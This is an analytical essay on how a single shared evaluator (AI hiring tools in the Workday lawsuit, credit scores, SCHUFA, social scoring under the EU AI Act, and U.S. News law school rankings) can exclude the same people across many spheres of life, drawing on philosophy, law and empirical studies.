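An American lawsuit is testing whether something like this has happened to real applicants. Workday sells employers software for handling job applications, including features that compare applicants with a vacancy. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at firms that used its AI tools and got none of them, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Some rejections allegedly came within hours.

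Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but she let Mobley argue that its tools have a "disparate impact", meaning that they look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications and its customers decide whom to reject.

A hundred rejections are hard to interpret on their own as evidence of a common judge. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, only about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. But someone with a 2% chance each time would have a 13% chance of failing that often. Separate employers could each have found an applicant unsuitable, or shared a prejudice, without using software to decide.

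In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) that she held Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen people. More than 15,000 applicants have since joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring a wider class action that also covers race, sex and disability.

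Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group. In effect, the company denies that these applicants faced a common judge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it argues that the lawsuit challenges three separate features, that two companies built them using different data, and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

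Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This suggests that many of the plaintiffs would have struggled without the AI. But people joined the lawsuit because employers had rejected them, so one would expect mostly rejections from both groups, whatever the software did. A fair comparison would include the applicants who got jobs.

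### The case against excluding the same people everywhere

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made the best-known argument against this kind of exclusion in 2022, in an article on what they call the "algorithmic leviathan". An applicant whom one firm misjudges can try the next, but that doesn't help if the next firm uses the same algorithm. Creel and Hellman object to this even when the people shut out don't share a trait such as race or sex. Someone whom every employer rejects because of an odd résumé layout hasn't suffered discrimination in the usual sense, but is just as excluded. According to Hedden and Raghavan, who set out the argument in order to answer it, Creel and Hellman even propose a ban on one company's algorithm dominating a whole sector of hiring or lending.

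In a later manuscript, Creel bases the objection on contractualism, the moral theory that a system is acceptable only if nobody it affects could reasonably reject it. She argues that people shut out by monoculture could reasonably reject it if some cheap and workable alternative would shut out fewer people, rather than just different ones. Her preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

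In the earlier example, ten firms that shared a ranking gave all their interviews to the same ten of 100 applicants. If each firm instead draws its ten at random from the top 30, each of those 30 has a one-in-three chance of an interview at each firm, and 98% of them get at least one. The number of people with no interview falls from 90 to about 70. The firms lose little by drawing at random unless the ranking reliably distinguishes the fifth applicant from the twenty-fifth, in which case they lose a lot.

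Employers who use language models may already be randomizing some decisions by accident. When an employer asks a model only once about the applicant with a 45% callback rate, it in effect enters her in a lottery. A firm that made its model's answers perfectly consistent would remove that lottery. This would help the firm treat applicants equally but reduce her chances across all firms.

### Whether a fixed number of jobs answers the objection

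Hedden and Raghavan's main reply is that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one whichever algorithms employers use. They accept that separate algorithms would get more people into work if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold. But firms would then have to create jobs for all the extra people who passed.

There are small exceptions, which Hedden and Raghavan partly acknowledge, because some searches may fail when firms all pursue the same candidates. The reply also doesn't show who goes without a job, or whether it is always the same people.

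Hedden and Raghavan argue that a person can miss out when firms use separate algorithms, even if the algorithms don't share a bias against a group. If every firm hires one person, an applicant who comes second on every list can still get no job. They are responding to a possible defense of separate algorithms, that one algorithm could easily be biased against a group but 90 are unlikely to share the bias. They also argue that if we know nothing about the algorithms, any group is equally likely to lose out whether firms share one algorithm or use separate ones.

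All ten post-trained language models that Bone and colleagues tested favoured younger applicants, so a market that used all ten would still disadvantage older people.

Human employers differ more in how biased they are. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of American firms in which 21% of the firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. Concentrating bias in a few employers may help an applicant only a little, even though she can apply elsewhere. Suppose that eight of ten employers would each interview an older applicant with probability 0.2, and the other two refuse to interview older people at all. Her chance of getting no interviews is 16.8%. If all ten are slightly biased instead, and each would interview her with probability 0.16, it is 17.5%. Spreading the same amount of bias evenly does little harm if the employers' decisions are otherwise independent, but much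 more if they also agree about which older applicants to reject.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture would leave the same people jobless every year, because a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance at work. They also show that polyculture can leave the same person without a job two years running, even if every firm reverses its ranking.

Their answer works better for some traits than for others. An applicant can gain a qualification but can't become younger, and a person with no job has no recent performance to show. A shared mistake could therefore keep someone out of work, and the resulting gap could hurt their applications a year later. Separate employers can also create this cycle, but an applicant has a better chance of escaping it if just one of them judges the applicant differently.

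Fairness might give another reason for lotteries. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something that can't be divided should have equal chances of getting it, and that people with unequal claims should have chances in proportion to their claims. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this applies to jobs, where it may be fair for the best applicant to win. They add that even on Broome's view, choosing the stronger applicant outright can be fairer than a coin toss. If two applicants' fair chances are 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger one is closer to those chances than giving each a 50% chance.

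That is right for those numbers, but if the fair chances are 55% and 45%, the coin toss comes much closer to them. This reply therefore doesn't refute a version of Creel's proposal that uses a lottery only among applicants whom a firm can barely tell apart.

### How much easier a shared algorithm is to audit

Hedden and Raghavan's other argument for monoculture is that it makes discrimination easier to find and fix. An experiment by Bone and colleagues supports this. The researchers showed each model eight versions of the same person, thousands of times over. A human recruiter would notice the repetition, and no one could afford to ask thousands of recruiters. The experiment's final run took about 24 hours on one chip.

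Mobley's case shows how much harder this is for people without access to the system. The plaintiffs asked for the application records of Workday's customers, and the court refused to order the company to hand them over. As Strydom explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (2026), the data belongs to the employers, who keep it in separate accounts that Workday isn't free to open. A shared algorithm doesn't help an auditor much when the evidence of its effects is split among thousands of employers. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it.

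A common supplier at least gives applicants a single company to sue. The court has let them treat Workday as an agent of the employers, though Strydom notes that this covers only what Workday's own AI does, not criteria an employer chose. Without a common supplier, Mobley would have needed a separate case against each firm that rejected him.

Auditors would also need to test several models together. Testing each model alone would reveal an age gap of almost 13 points in one and about 1 point in another, but not whether an applicant rejected by one has any chance with the rest. Bone and colleagues want regulators to measure how much different firms' biases overlap. Kim and colleagues note that New York City already makes companies audit their hiring algorithms, but that hardly anyone has studied the correlations between these algorithms.

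### Trust and reputation

The fixed-places reply holds only if the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this, using film awards as an example. Every awards show could honour the same actor, so if they all used one ranking, fewer actors would win anything. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the problem, because nobody would watch the later shows if the results were always the same.

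Trust isn't in fixed supply, so each judge can trust everyone who meets its standard. Hedden and Raghavan set this possibility aside for hiring because it would require extra jobs, so their reply fails for trust.

Competition is also a weaker safeguard for personal judgments. A landlord who finds a reliable tenant whom others have overlooked fills the flat and learns that the others were wrong. Someone who wrongly avoids an acquaintance after asking a chatbot whether to believe him usually doesn't find out what they missed.

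The benefits of trust are often in limited supply, however. Hedden and Raghavan point out that lenders have only so much money to lend, so a shared algorithm shouldn't reduce the number of people who get credit by much. If every bank wrongly distrusts one borrower, another borrower gets the loan. But nobody gains the good reputation that the first borrower lost, and she will still lack it when a landlord or business partner consults the same algorithm.

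A shared judge has an advantage against people who don't deserve trust. A swindler needs only one person to believe him. Suppose ten people each rely on a judge with a 20% chance of mistaking him for an honest man. If the judges are independent, he has an 89% chance of fooling at least one. If all ten people share a judge, his chance is 20%. The expected number of victims is two in either case, because if he fools the shared judge, he fools all ten people. With separate judges, someone who wasn't fooled can also warn the others, but this helps only if they talk about him before he reaches them.

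### Rank

The fixed-places reply works within a single ranking, because only one person can come first and nobody can fall without someone else rising. The average position among 100 people is 50.5 however unfair the judge is.

Ten firms that adopt the same algorithm still have ten jobs to fill, but the number of rankings isn't fixed. If ten groups that each had their own idea of whom to look up to adopt the same ranking, ten first places become one. A common judge can therefore reduce the number of people who rank highly anywhere, even though it can't lower the average rank.

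If ten judges independently rank the same 100 people, a person's best position is on average about tenth. If the judges share a ranking, each person has the same position with every judge, and half the people are always in the bottom half. People who could have chosen their company lose the most. Someone who is bad at sales but cooks well can spend time with people who care about food, but that improves his standing only if they judge him by his cooking and not by the shared ranking.

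## Credit scores used outside lending

Credit scores have been something close to a common judge of people in the United States for more than thirty years. A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan, and the vast majority of Americans have a FICO score, the best-known kind. Lenders use it to decide who gets a mortgage or a credit card. The credit record behind the score can also affect whether a person can rent a flat, what they pay for insurance and whether they get a job.

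### How one score replaced many loan officers

Before lenders had scores, an underwriter read an applicant's credit report and judged the risk. FICO, the company that makes the score, calls this subjective and inefficient. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the sentencing studies make it plausible that two underwriters would often have disagreed about the same borrower.

FICO introduced its first credit score in 1958, but for three decades it built separate models for separate clients. According to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms*, a bank's model wouldn't work for a department store, because the two had different customers. A borrower who did badly under one model could do well under another. In 1989 it released a "universal" score that any lender could buy ready-made.

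The FICO score became standard in 1995 through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Marketplace reports that they decided every mortgage application would need a FICO score. But American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring* says that Freddie Mac at first only asked lenders to add scores to their usual review and to examine low scorers most rigorously. Lenders kept their discretion, but those that hoped to sell mortgages to Freddie Mac had good reason to treat its request as a rule.

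FICO keeps its formula secret, but MOD Boulder's *Three Little Numbers* gives the usual approximation: payment history counts for 35%, the amount owed for 30%, the length of the credit history for 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types for 10% each. Scores range from 300 to 850 and don't take income into account.

Most people have several credit scores. Three national agencies keep separate files on them, FICO has released several versions of its formula, and its rival VantageScore uses the same agencies' records. These scores all draw on much the same borrowing history, so someone who has missed payments will usually score low on all of them.

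### Wider access to credit

Congress asked the Federal Reserve to study how credit scoring had affected borrowers. For the resulting *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), staff matched the credit records of 301,536 people with government data on their race, sex and age. They had each person's record from two dates 18 months apart, so they could compare scores with later repayment. In every major demographic group, people with higher scores defaulted less often.

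The Federal Reserve concluded that credit had become easier to get over the previous 25 years and that scoring had probably helped. Scores let lenders assess strangers at low cost, so they can compete for customers in towns where they have no branch. Scores also leave less room for a loan officer's prejudice. But there was little direct evidence that scoring had helped, partly because it had become widespread decades earlier. Any common judge is hard to evaluate once everyone uses it, because there is no group without it for comparison.

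The case that credit scoring widened access to credit is stronger than the case that it made access more equal. The Federal Reserve found no compelling evidence that scoring had helped any demographic group markedly more than the others.

Everyone who uses the same score also shares its errors. Recent immigrants repaid better than their scores predicted, because a short American credit history makes an experienced adult look like a young borrower. A loan officer who knew the family might have allowed for that, but every lender that relies on the score will underrate these immigrants. The Federal Reserve suggested adding rent and other regular bills to credit records, which would give newcomers more ways to show that they pay on time. The scores erred in the other direction for Black borrowers, who on average repaid somewhat worse than others with the same score.

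More recent work suggests that the score is a mediocre predictor even of lending risk. *Credit Scores* (2024) describes a machine-learning model that predicts default substantially better than a widely used score. The score misclassified people with low scores most severely, and they are the most likely to be refused. The paper also cites evidence that mortgage delinquencies rose markedly among high scorers in the housing crisis of 2007–09. Lenders who trusted the same scores would all have underestimated the risk of lending to these borrowers.

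### How credit records reached landlords, insurers and employers

American landlords check credit reports to screen tenants, and insurers use them to set premiums. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021) report in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* that about 60% of employers in a 2010 survey checked the credit of at least some applicants. Employers usually see the report rather than the score, so decisions outside lending often depend on the underlying record.

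Landlords have a better reason to look at credit records than insurers or employers do, because rent is a monthly debt. Insurers have a statistical reason, since the Federal Trade Commission found in 2007 that scores built from credit records predict car insurance claims. Employers' reasons are more doubtful. Credit agencies and screening firms market credit reports as evidence of an applicant's character and risk of fraud, while critics say the reports have nothing to do with how well someone works.

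An error in a credit report reaches everyone who uses the report. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer and Credit Reporting, Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (2015) warns that correcting a report can be time-consuming and perhaps ineffective. A wrongly recorded default could therefore lose someone a flat and a job offer as well as a loan.

### What happened when states banned employer credit checks

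Washington restricted employers' use of credit reports in 2007, and ten other states had done so by 2016. To study the effects of these laws, Friedberg and colleagues used a government survey that followed 42,030 households from 2008 to 2013. They compared changes among unemployed people in states that introduced restrictions with changes among those in states that didn't.

The survey contained no credit reports, so the researchers looked at the 27% of unemployed people who said they had recently failed to meet an essential expense. This is a reasonable stand-in for a low credit score, because in another survey 57% of people who found it very difficult to pay their bills had a low score, compared with 19% of the rest.

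After a ban, these distressed job seekers found work at a 28% higher rate. Friedberg and colleagues estimate that this shortened an average 26-week search by roughly seven weeks, worth about $3,700 in earnings. The reduction would be closer to six weeks if the chance of finding a job were the same every week. The improvement began only after the bans, and only among people looking for the kinds of job the bans covered, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

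Other job seekers may have missed out on those jobs. The study found no significant effect on total employment. Distressed people were about a quarter of the unemployed, so if both groups started with similar job-finding rates, a fall of around 10% in everyone else's rate would have cancelled the distressed group's gain. Friedberg and colleagues found no clear fall but couldn't rule out one that large.

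In *No More Credit Score*, Ballance, Clifford and Shoag compared neighbourhoods to see who lost out from bans on employer credit checks. Employment rose by 3.7% to 7.5% where the average score was below 620, and fell in relative terms where it was between 630 and 650. In 74 million online job adverts, they found that employers in low-score areas began to require degrees and experience more often. Unemployment among Black people of prime working age rose by one percentage point relative to that of white people.

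In *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson (2025) found a similar harm from bans on employers' use of credit reports. The bans reduced job-finding among Black job seekers by three percentage points and increased involuntary job losses among newly hired Black workers by four. Bartik and Nelson attribute this mainly to employers relying more on tools such as interviews, whose errors have a standard deviation about 60% larger for Black applicants than for white ones.

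Suppose that an interview's errors are as large as the real differences among white applicants. A careful employer would then rate each white applicant halfway between the average and what the interview suggested. If the errors are 60% larger for Black applicants, the same employer should move only 28% of the way from the average, so an excellent interview does little to raise the rating of an excellent Black candidate, whom a clean credit report would have helped. A common judge can therefore be biased or irrelevant in some respects and still treat a disadvantaged group better than the judges who replace it.

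Studies of people whose credit records improve disagree about how much the record matters for work. *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) studied pawnshop borrowers in Sweden who had defaulted. One more year of negative information on their records reduced their employment by three percentage points and their earnings by $1,000. Their borrowing fell by only a quarter as much as their earnings, so the record hurt their work more than their access to credit.

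American credit agencies delete bankruptcies from people's reports after seven to ten years. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, found that people then borrow far more, but that their employment and earnings hardly change. In a 2017 version, Dobbie and colleagues reported that deleted bankruptcies still predicted trouble with credit but not how people fared at work. Friedberg and colleagues suggest that bans on employer credit checks have had different results partly because a ban hides every missed payment and court judgment, while the deletion hides only the bankruptcy.

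### Walzer's separate spheres

The philosopher Michael Walzer explained in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) why it can be wrong for success or failure to spread like this. He holds that different goods should be distributed on different grounds. Medical care should go to the sick, public office to the qualified and punishment to the guilty. Each good has its own sphere, and the standard for distributing it comes from what people in a society think it is for.

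Walzer objects less to inequality within a sphere than to what he calls dominance, in which having one good gets a person the others. It may be acceptable for some people to be much richer than others, but not for them to buy votes or acquittals. Under his ideal, complex equality, nobody's standing in one sphere undercuts their standing in another. This is one form of pluralism, the coexistence of several standards for a good life or a worthy person.

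Even partial dominance makes a large difference. Suppose that five spheres (loans, housing, work, insurance and friendship) each sort people into a better half and a worse half. If they sort independently, one person in 32 lands in the worse half in all five, but if they all use the same score, half of all people land there.

Now suppose that each sphere gives equal weight to the shared score and to its own independent judgement, and that the score and the judgements vary equally around an average of zero. A person lands in the worse half everywhere if their shared score is further below zero than the best of their five separate judgements is above it. This means that the score, with its sign reversed, must be larger than all five judgements. Each of these six numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability is one in six, more than five times as high as with independent spheres.

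Some uses of credit records violate Walzer's principle more clearly than others. A lender deciding whom to give credit can learn something from a bankruptcy, but an employer learns much less from it about who would make a good nurse. Insurance is a harder case because credit records do predict claims. If insurance exists to charge each person for their own risk, the record is relevant, but if it exists to share misfortune, using someone's debts to raise their premium looks like dominance. Walzer would have us consult the shared meaning of insurance, but people don't agree on one. A standard objection to his theory is that it depends on such agreement, and the objection is strongest in disputed cases like this, where we would want the theory's help.

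### Fishkin's bottlenecks

The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin avoids this problem by asking how many routes to a good life a society leaves open. His book *Bottlenecks* (2014) develops a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, which *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) retells. In a society where warriors receive all the wealth and esteem, a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes one. Warriors' children win more often because they eat better and train with their parents. Giving every child the same training from birth would make the contest fair, but people better suited to be scribes or craftsmen would still have no route to wealth or esteem.

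The contest is a bottleneck, a narrow test that people must pass to reach many opportunities. Fishkin measures a bottleneck's severity by its pervasiveness (how many people and opportunities it affects) and its strictness (whether failing is an absolute bar or a slight disadvantage). Severity is separate from legitimacy, which depends on whether the test is well justified. Even a fully legitimate test can be so severe that a society should open ways around it.

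By this measure, the credit score is strict in lending and pervasive but much less strict elsewhere. Most American employers who check credit let applicants explain a bad report, and they can also use interviews and references. But in Fishkin's theory, the connections between bottlenecks matter too. A person who loses a job may miss payments, and the damaged credit record may then make it harder to find another job or a flat near one. Each landlord and employer may give the record only modest weight, and none of them can see the combined effect.

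Fishkin draws four principles from this. A society should have several values and goals, make valued goods less competitive, offer several paths to them, and have several sources of authority over all of this. Jain and colleagues apply the theory to algorithms and argue that people with different characteristics must have a range of real chances at opportunities they value. In their view, variety in the models, criteria or decision-makers is useful only as a way to bring that about.

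A society could judge everyone by one algorithm and one criterion without shutting anyone out permanently. In one thought experiment, a single algorithm in a rich society gives a good life to 99% of people and changes each year so that it excludes a different 1%. Jain and colleagues accept that a single algorithm could provide enough opportunity, for instance by including some randomness.

The example assumes that whoever runs the algorithm keeps changing it. If they stopped, the excluded 1% would have nobody else to turn to. That is a reason to value having several decision-makers even when a single one behaves well, and to side with Fishkin, who lists having several sources of authority as a principle in its own right.

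Jain and colleagues also exclude variety in a society's values from their account, because the choice of algorithm rarely determines which roles a society rewards. This seems right for credit scores, since few people think a credit score of 800 makes someone admirable. However, *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (2019) cites a 2016 *Washington Post* report that some Chinese dating sites encouraged users to show off a commercial credit score.

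### An assistant that judges anyone for any purpose

A credit score uses one kind of data to predict whether someone will repay a debt, and problems start when people use it to judge something else. A general assistant such as ChatGPT has no single intended use, so people can ask it directly whether a man would be a reliable tenant, a good nurse or a good husband.

In one way, an assistant could serve Walzer's aim of judging people by a separate standard in each sphere. An employer who sees a default on a credit report can't tell whether it came from gambling or a hospital bill. An assistant with the details could tell, or could set the default aside as irrelevant to nursing. It could keep the standards separate more carefully than many people do, since people who dislike someone's politics often come to doubt his competence too.

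The spheres of life used to stay separate without anyone's effort, because a bank manager knew nothing about an applicant's quarrel with her sister, and the sister's friends hadn't seen the bank's file. If they all consult one model, the spheres stay separate only if the model keeps them separate. If it misread someone's manner, the mistake would count against them in every sphere, even if the model applied the right standard in each. Making a good impression on the model could then become a dominant good in Walzer's sense. The calculation with five spheres also applies here. Even if the judgements are only half shared, one person in six ends up on the losing side in all five.

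In Fishkin's terms, an assistant could be more pervasive than any credit score, because people can consult it about friendship and character as well as money. Its strictness is probably low, since people can ignore its advice, but nobody knows how often they do. Lenders keep records of whom they refuse, but there is no record when someone stops returning a friend's calls after asking a chatbot about him.

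It's also harder to show that an assistant's verdicts are legitimate. The Federal Reserve could check credit scores against repayments, but there is no comparable record of who turned out to be a good friend, and people would disagree about how to compile one. Jain and colleagues could reasonably set values aside for credit scoring, but not for a judge that people also ask whom to admire.

### The SCHUFA judgment

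European law already deals with companies that score people for others to act on. After a lender refused a German woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, about her data. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

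That argument mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. If only the lender decides, SCHUFA doesn't have to explain the score under these rules, and the lender can't explain it because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

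In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score. The court reasoned that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay, and that this calculation was automated. It considered the effect significant because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

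Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include the rights to have a human step in, to give one's side and to contest the result. The person can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved. The German court that referred the case later decided that SCHUFA must explain the factors and weights behind the 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

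A court in Bremen has since awarded 1,000 euros to a man whose SCHUFA score had prevented him from renting a house or getting insurance, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*.

Under the judgment, the same score can be a decision when one bank follows it automatically but not when another treats it as one factor among many, as Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The agency has to know which rules apply before it can know what its customers will do. The Court left national courts to settle this case by case, and a rejected applicant can rarely see how much weight the bank gave the score.

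On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned four judgments about SCHUFA credit scores and sent the cases back to Dresden for retrial, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Nicolas (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the deciding question is whether a company relied significantly on the score in its contract decision. SCHUFA doesn't have to disclose anything more for now, but Hesse (2026) notes in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that the court made it easier for consumers to prove their case.

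The rulings attracted little attention because SCHUFA is already replacing the scoring model they concern. Hubrig (2026) argues in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* that they still set a dangerous course. Germany has also written new scoring rules into section 37a of its data protection act, effective November 2026. In *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the consumer federation vzbv describes these rules as the country's first comprehensive legal basis for scoring.

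### China's social credit system

China does not give every citizen a single national score, though many people believe it does. The plan its State Council published in 2014 covered government, business, the courts and society at large, and much of the resulting system concerns whether companies obey regulations.

The belief probably comes from treating several separate schemes as one. China's highest court publishes a blacklist of people who are able to obey a court judgment, usually by paying a debt, but don't. People on the list can't buy plane tickets or travel on high-speed trains. Some cities have tried points schemes for residents. In Rongcheng, in eastern China, people started with 1,000 points and gained or lost them for their conduct. Sesame Credit, the score on the dating sites, is a commercial product from an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba.

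The blacklist may breach Walzer's principle more clearly than a national score would. According to official documents, someone who breaks trust in one place should face restrictions everywhere, so failure in one sphere is meant to bring penalties in others. In December 2020, after local authorities had added more and more kinds of misconduct to their lists, the government told officials that such penalties need a basis in law.

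### The EU's ban on social scoring

The EU's AI Act has prohibited social scoring since February 2025. The ban, in Article 5(1)(c), covers private companies as well as governments. It applies only when an AI system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics, and the resulting social score leads to worse treatment. That treatment must also either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

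The condition about unrelated contexts is close to Walzer's principle in legal form. Guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025, which don't bind courts, apply this condition to financial data. They allow ordinary credit scoring based on someone's income, spending and debts if it is relevant to creditworthiness and complies with consumer law. Their example of a prohibited practice is an insurer that obtains a bank's data on people's spending, which has no bearing on their eligibility for life insurance, and has an AI system use it to set premiums.

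The table compares that example with two ways of using an assistant. Its last two columns are based on the text of the Act, not on any ruling.

| Element | Insurer uses bank data | Landlord asks an assistant about an applicant | Someone asks an assistant about a friend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluates behaviour or character | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Over a period of time | Yes | Doubtful for one question | Doubtful for one question |
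| Leads to worse treatment | Higher premium | Refusal, if the landlord follows the answer | Perhaps a lost friendship |
| Unrelated context or disproportionate | Unrelated | Depends on the evidence and the refusal | Depends on the evidence and the reaction |

The ban is hard to apply to assistants mainly because it covers only evaluation over a period of time. Under the guidelines, that means more than a one-off rating from a single specific context, and most questions to a chatbot produce only a one-off rating of that kind. The Act also doesn't define "social score", so it's unclear whether a paragraph of prose is one. A letting agency that ran every applicant's social media history through a model would come much closer to the ban than a landlord who asked one question. The friend is also exempt because the Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

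The SCHUFA judgment could apply to the landlord more easily. Genicot expects it to matter whenever one body produces a score or profile and another uses it. If a landlord rejects whoever the assistant advises against, the advice plays the same role as the score did for the banks. But the gap that the Court closed for credit agencies partly reopens, because the landlord can't explain how the model reached its answer, and the model's developer, unlike SCHUFA, may not know that its product was used this way.

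The GDPR also exempts purely personal activity, so someone who asks an assistant about a friend has no duty to tell the friend or explain anything. When the person asking isn't acting for a business or a public body, the limits on an assistant's answers about people come mostly from its developer's rules.

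## Law school rankings: how people change when one evaluator counts

A borrower who learns that late payments lower a credit score can start paying on time. This is an example of reactivity, the way people and institutions change because someone is measuring them. Lenders want this reaction, but people can also put less effort into whatever a measure leaves out. This effect is strongest when one evaluator matters far more than the rest, as has long been true for American law schools.

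*U.S. News & World Report*, a news magazine, first ranked law schools in 1987. *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings* (Frye and Ryan, 2025) lists more than a dozen rivals, which rank schools by measures such as graduates' jobs or professors' citations. Cooley Law School created one that gave a lot of weight to library size, and critics said it flattered Cooley. But Frye and Ryan write that people who mention a law school's rank invariably mean its rank in U.S. News.

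For most of its history, this ranking mainly measured prestige. Surveys of professors, lawyers and judges made up 40% of a school's score. Selectivity made up another 25%, including 12.5% for new students' median admission test score (usually on the LSAT) and 10% for their undergraduate grades.

### What law schools did to rise

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the effects of law school rankings in an article, *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), and a book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). For the book, they drew on more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and law students, and on their own observations of law schools.

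Schools moved money towards whatever the formula measured. They shifted scholarships from students who needed aid to students with high test scores, because enrolling a poorer student with an ordinary score doesn't help a school's rank. They also spent heavily on brochures for the people who fill in the reputation surveys.

Admissions offices gave test scores more weight. Some steered applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which U.S. News left out of its calculation at the time. Careers staff put more time into finding out whether graduates had jobs, which left less time for helping them find work. Some schools gave their own graduates temporary jobs so that they would count as employed.

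Much of this evidence is administrators' own account of their motives, and a dean who has cut aid for poorer students has a reason to blame the rankings. But some of the changes are hard to explain any other way, such as steering applicants with low test scores into part-time programs, which doesn't make them easier to teach.

In *Strength in Numbers?* (2006), Sauder and Espeland also compared law schools with business schools, which several publications rank by different methods. Business schools worried about rankings too, but a school that fell in one ranking could point to another, and it had no single formula to guide its spending. The two kinds of school differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it suggests that schools react less to each ranking when there are several.

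### How a small difference in score grows

A ranking has to put schools in order even when they are almost equal. In academics' ratings from the 2026 reputation survey, Columbia, New York University (NYU) and Berkeley tie for fifth place with 4.5 points out of 5, according to TaxProf Blog (2026). Cornell, Northwestern and UCLA tie for 13th with 4.2.

Stanford and Yale shared first place for three years, until Stanford took it alone in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026) attributes this partly to employment. Of Stanford's 199 graduates in 2024, 98.4% had long-term, full-time jobs or were in further study, compared with 96.2% of Yale's 215. The gap would have closed if about five more of Yale's graduates had found such jobs.

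Espeland and Sauder describe how such a difference can become real. Applicants treat the higher rank as a sign of quality, so the school that was slightly ahead attracts stronger students, which raises its score the next year. Professors who know little about a distant school rate it partly by its last rank, so the reputation survey partly repeats earlier rankings. Universities also consider rank when deciding how much money to give their law schools.

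Some 30 years ago, David Lat chose the highest-ranked law school that admitted him. In his Bloomberg Law column *Say Goodbye to the Era of Never Changing Law School Rankings* (2026), he says that losing even one place can damage a school's brand.

### The boycott of 2022

On 16 November 2022, Yale announced that it would stop taking part in the rankings, although it had always come first. In *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report Rankings*, its dean, Gerken (2022), called the rankings "profoundly flawed" and complained that improvements to the school could "perversely work to lower our scores". Her examples included support for public-interest careers and need-based aid, which fits what Espeland and Sauder had found.

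Harvard withdrew the same day, Hurtado and Maglione reported in *‘Profoundly flawed’* (2022). Berkeley, Georgetown, Columbia and Stanford were among the next to leave, according to IAALS's *Law Schools Pull Out of U.S. News Rankings* (2022). More than 60 schools eventually joined them.

None of the law schools that boycotted the U.S. News ranking got out of it. U.S. News changed its formula to rely more on data that schools have to report to the American Bar Association, which accredits them, so it no longer needed their help. *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (TaxProf Blog, 2025) shows that 14 of the schools still withholding data in the third year ranked 18th or higher. Penn ranked fourth in 2026, in the fourth year since it said it would stop submitting data (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2026). Refusing to cooperate with a common judge doesn't help a school much if the judge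 can find what it needs elsewhere and everyone still reads the result.

The boycott did change the criteria. Employment and passing the bar exam, which graduates must do to practise law, now make up 58% of the score. Reputation has fallen from 40% to 25% and selectivity from 25% to 10%. A school therefore gains less from paying to attract students with high test scores and more from getting its students into work, which seems a clear improvement for applicants.

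Ranks also change more under the new formula. Derek Muller, a law professor who predicts the rankings from public data, says the formula has increased compression (more schools with nearly equal scores) and volatility, according to Above the Law (2025). Above the Law blames the boycott and doubts that the schools' motives were as noble as they said. Frye and Ryan suspect that U.S. News wanted volatility, because schools pay more attention to a ranking in which they can fall. The boycott seems to me the simpler explanation, since it forced U.S. News to replace some of its data.

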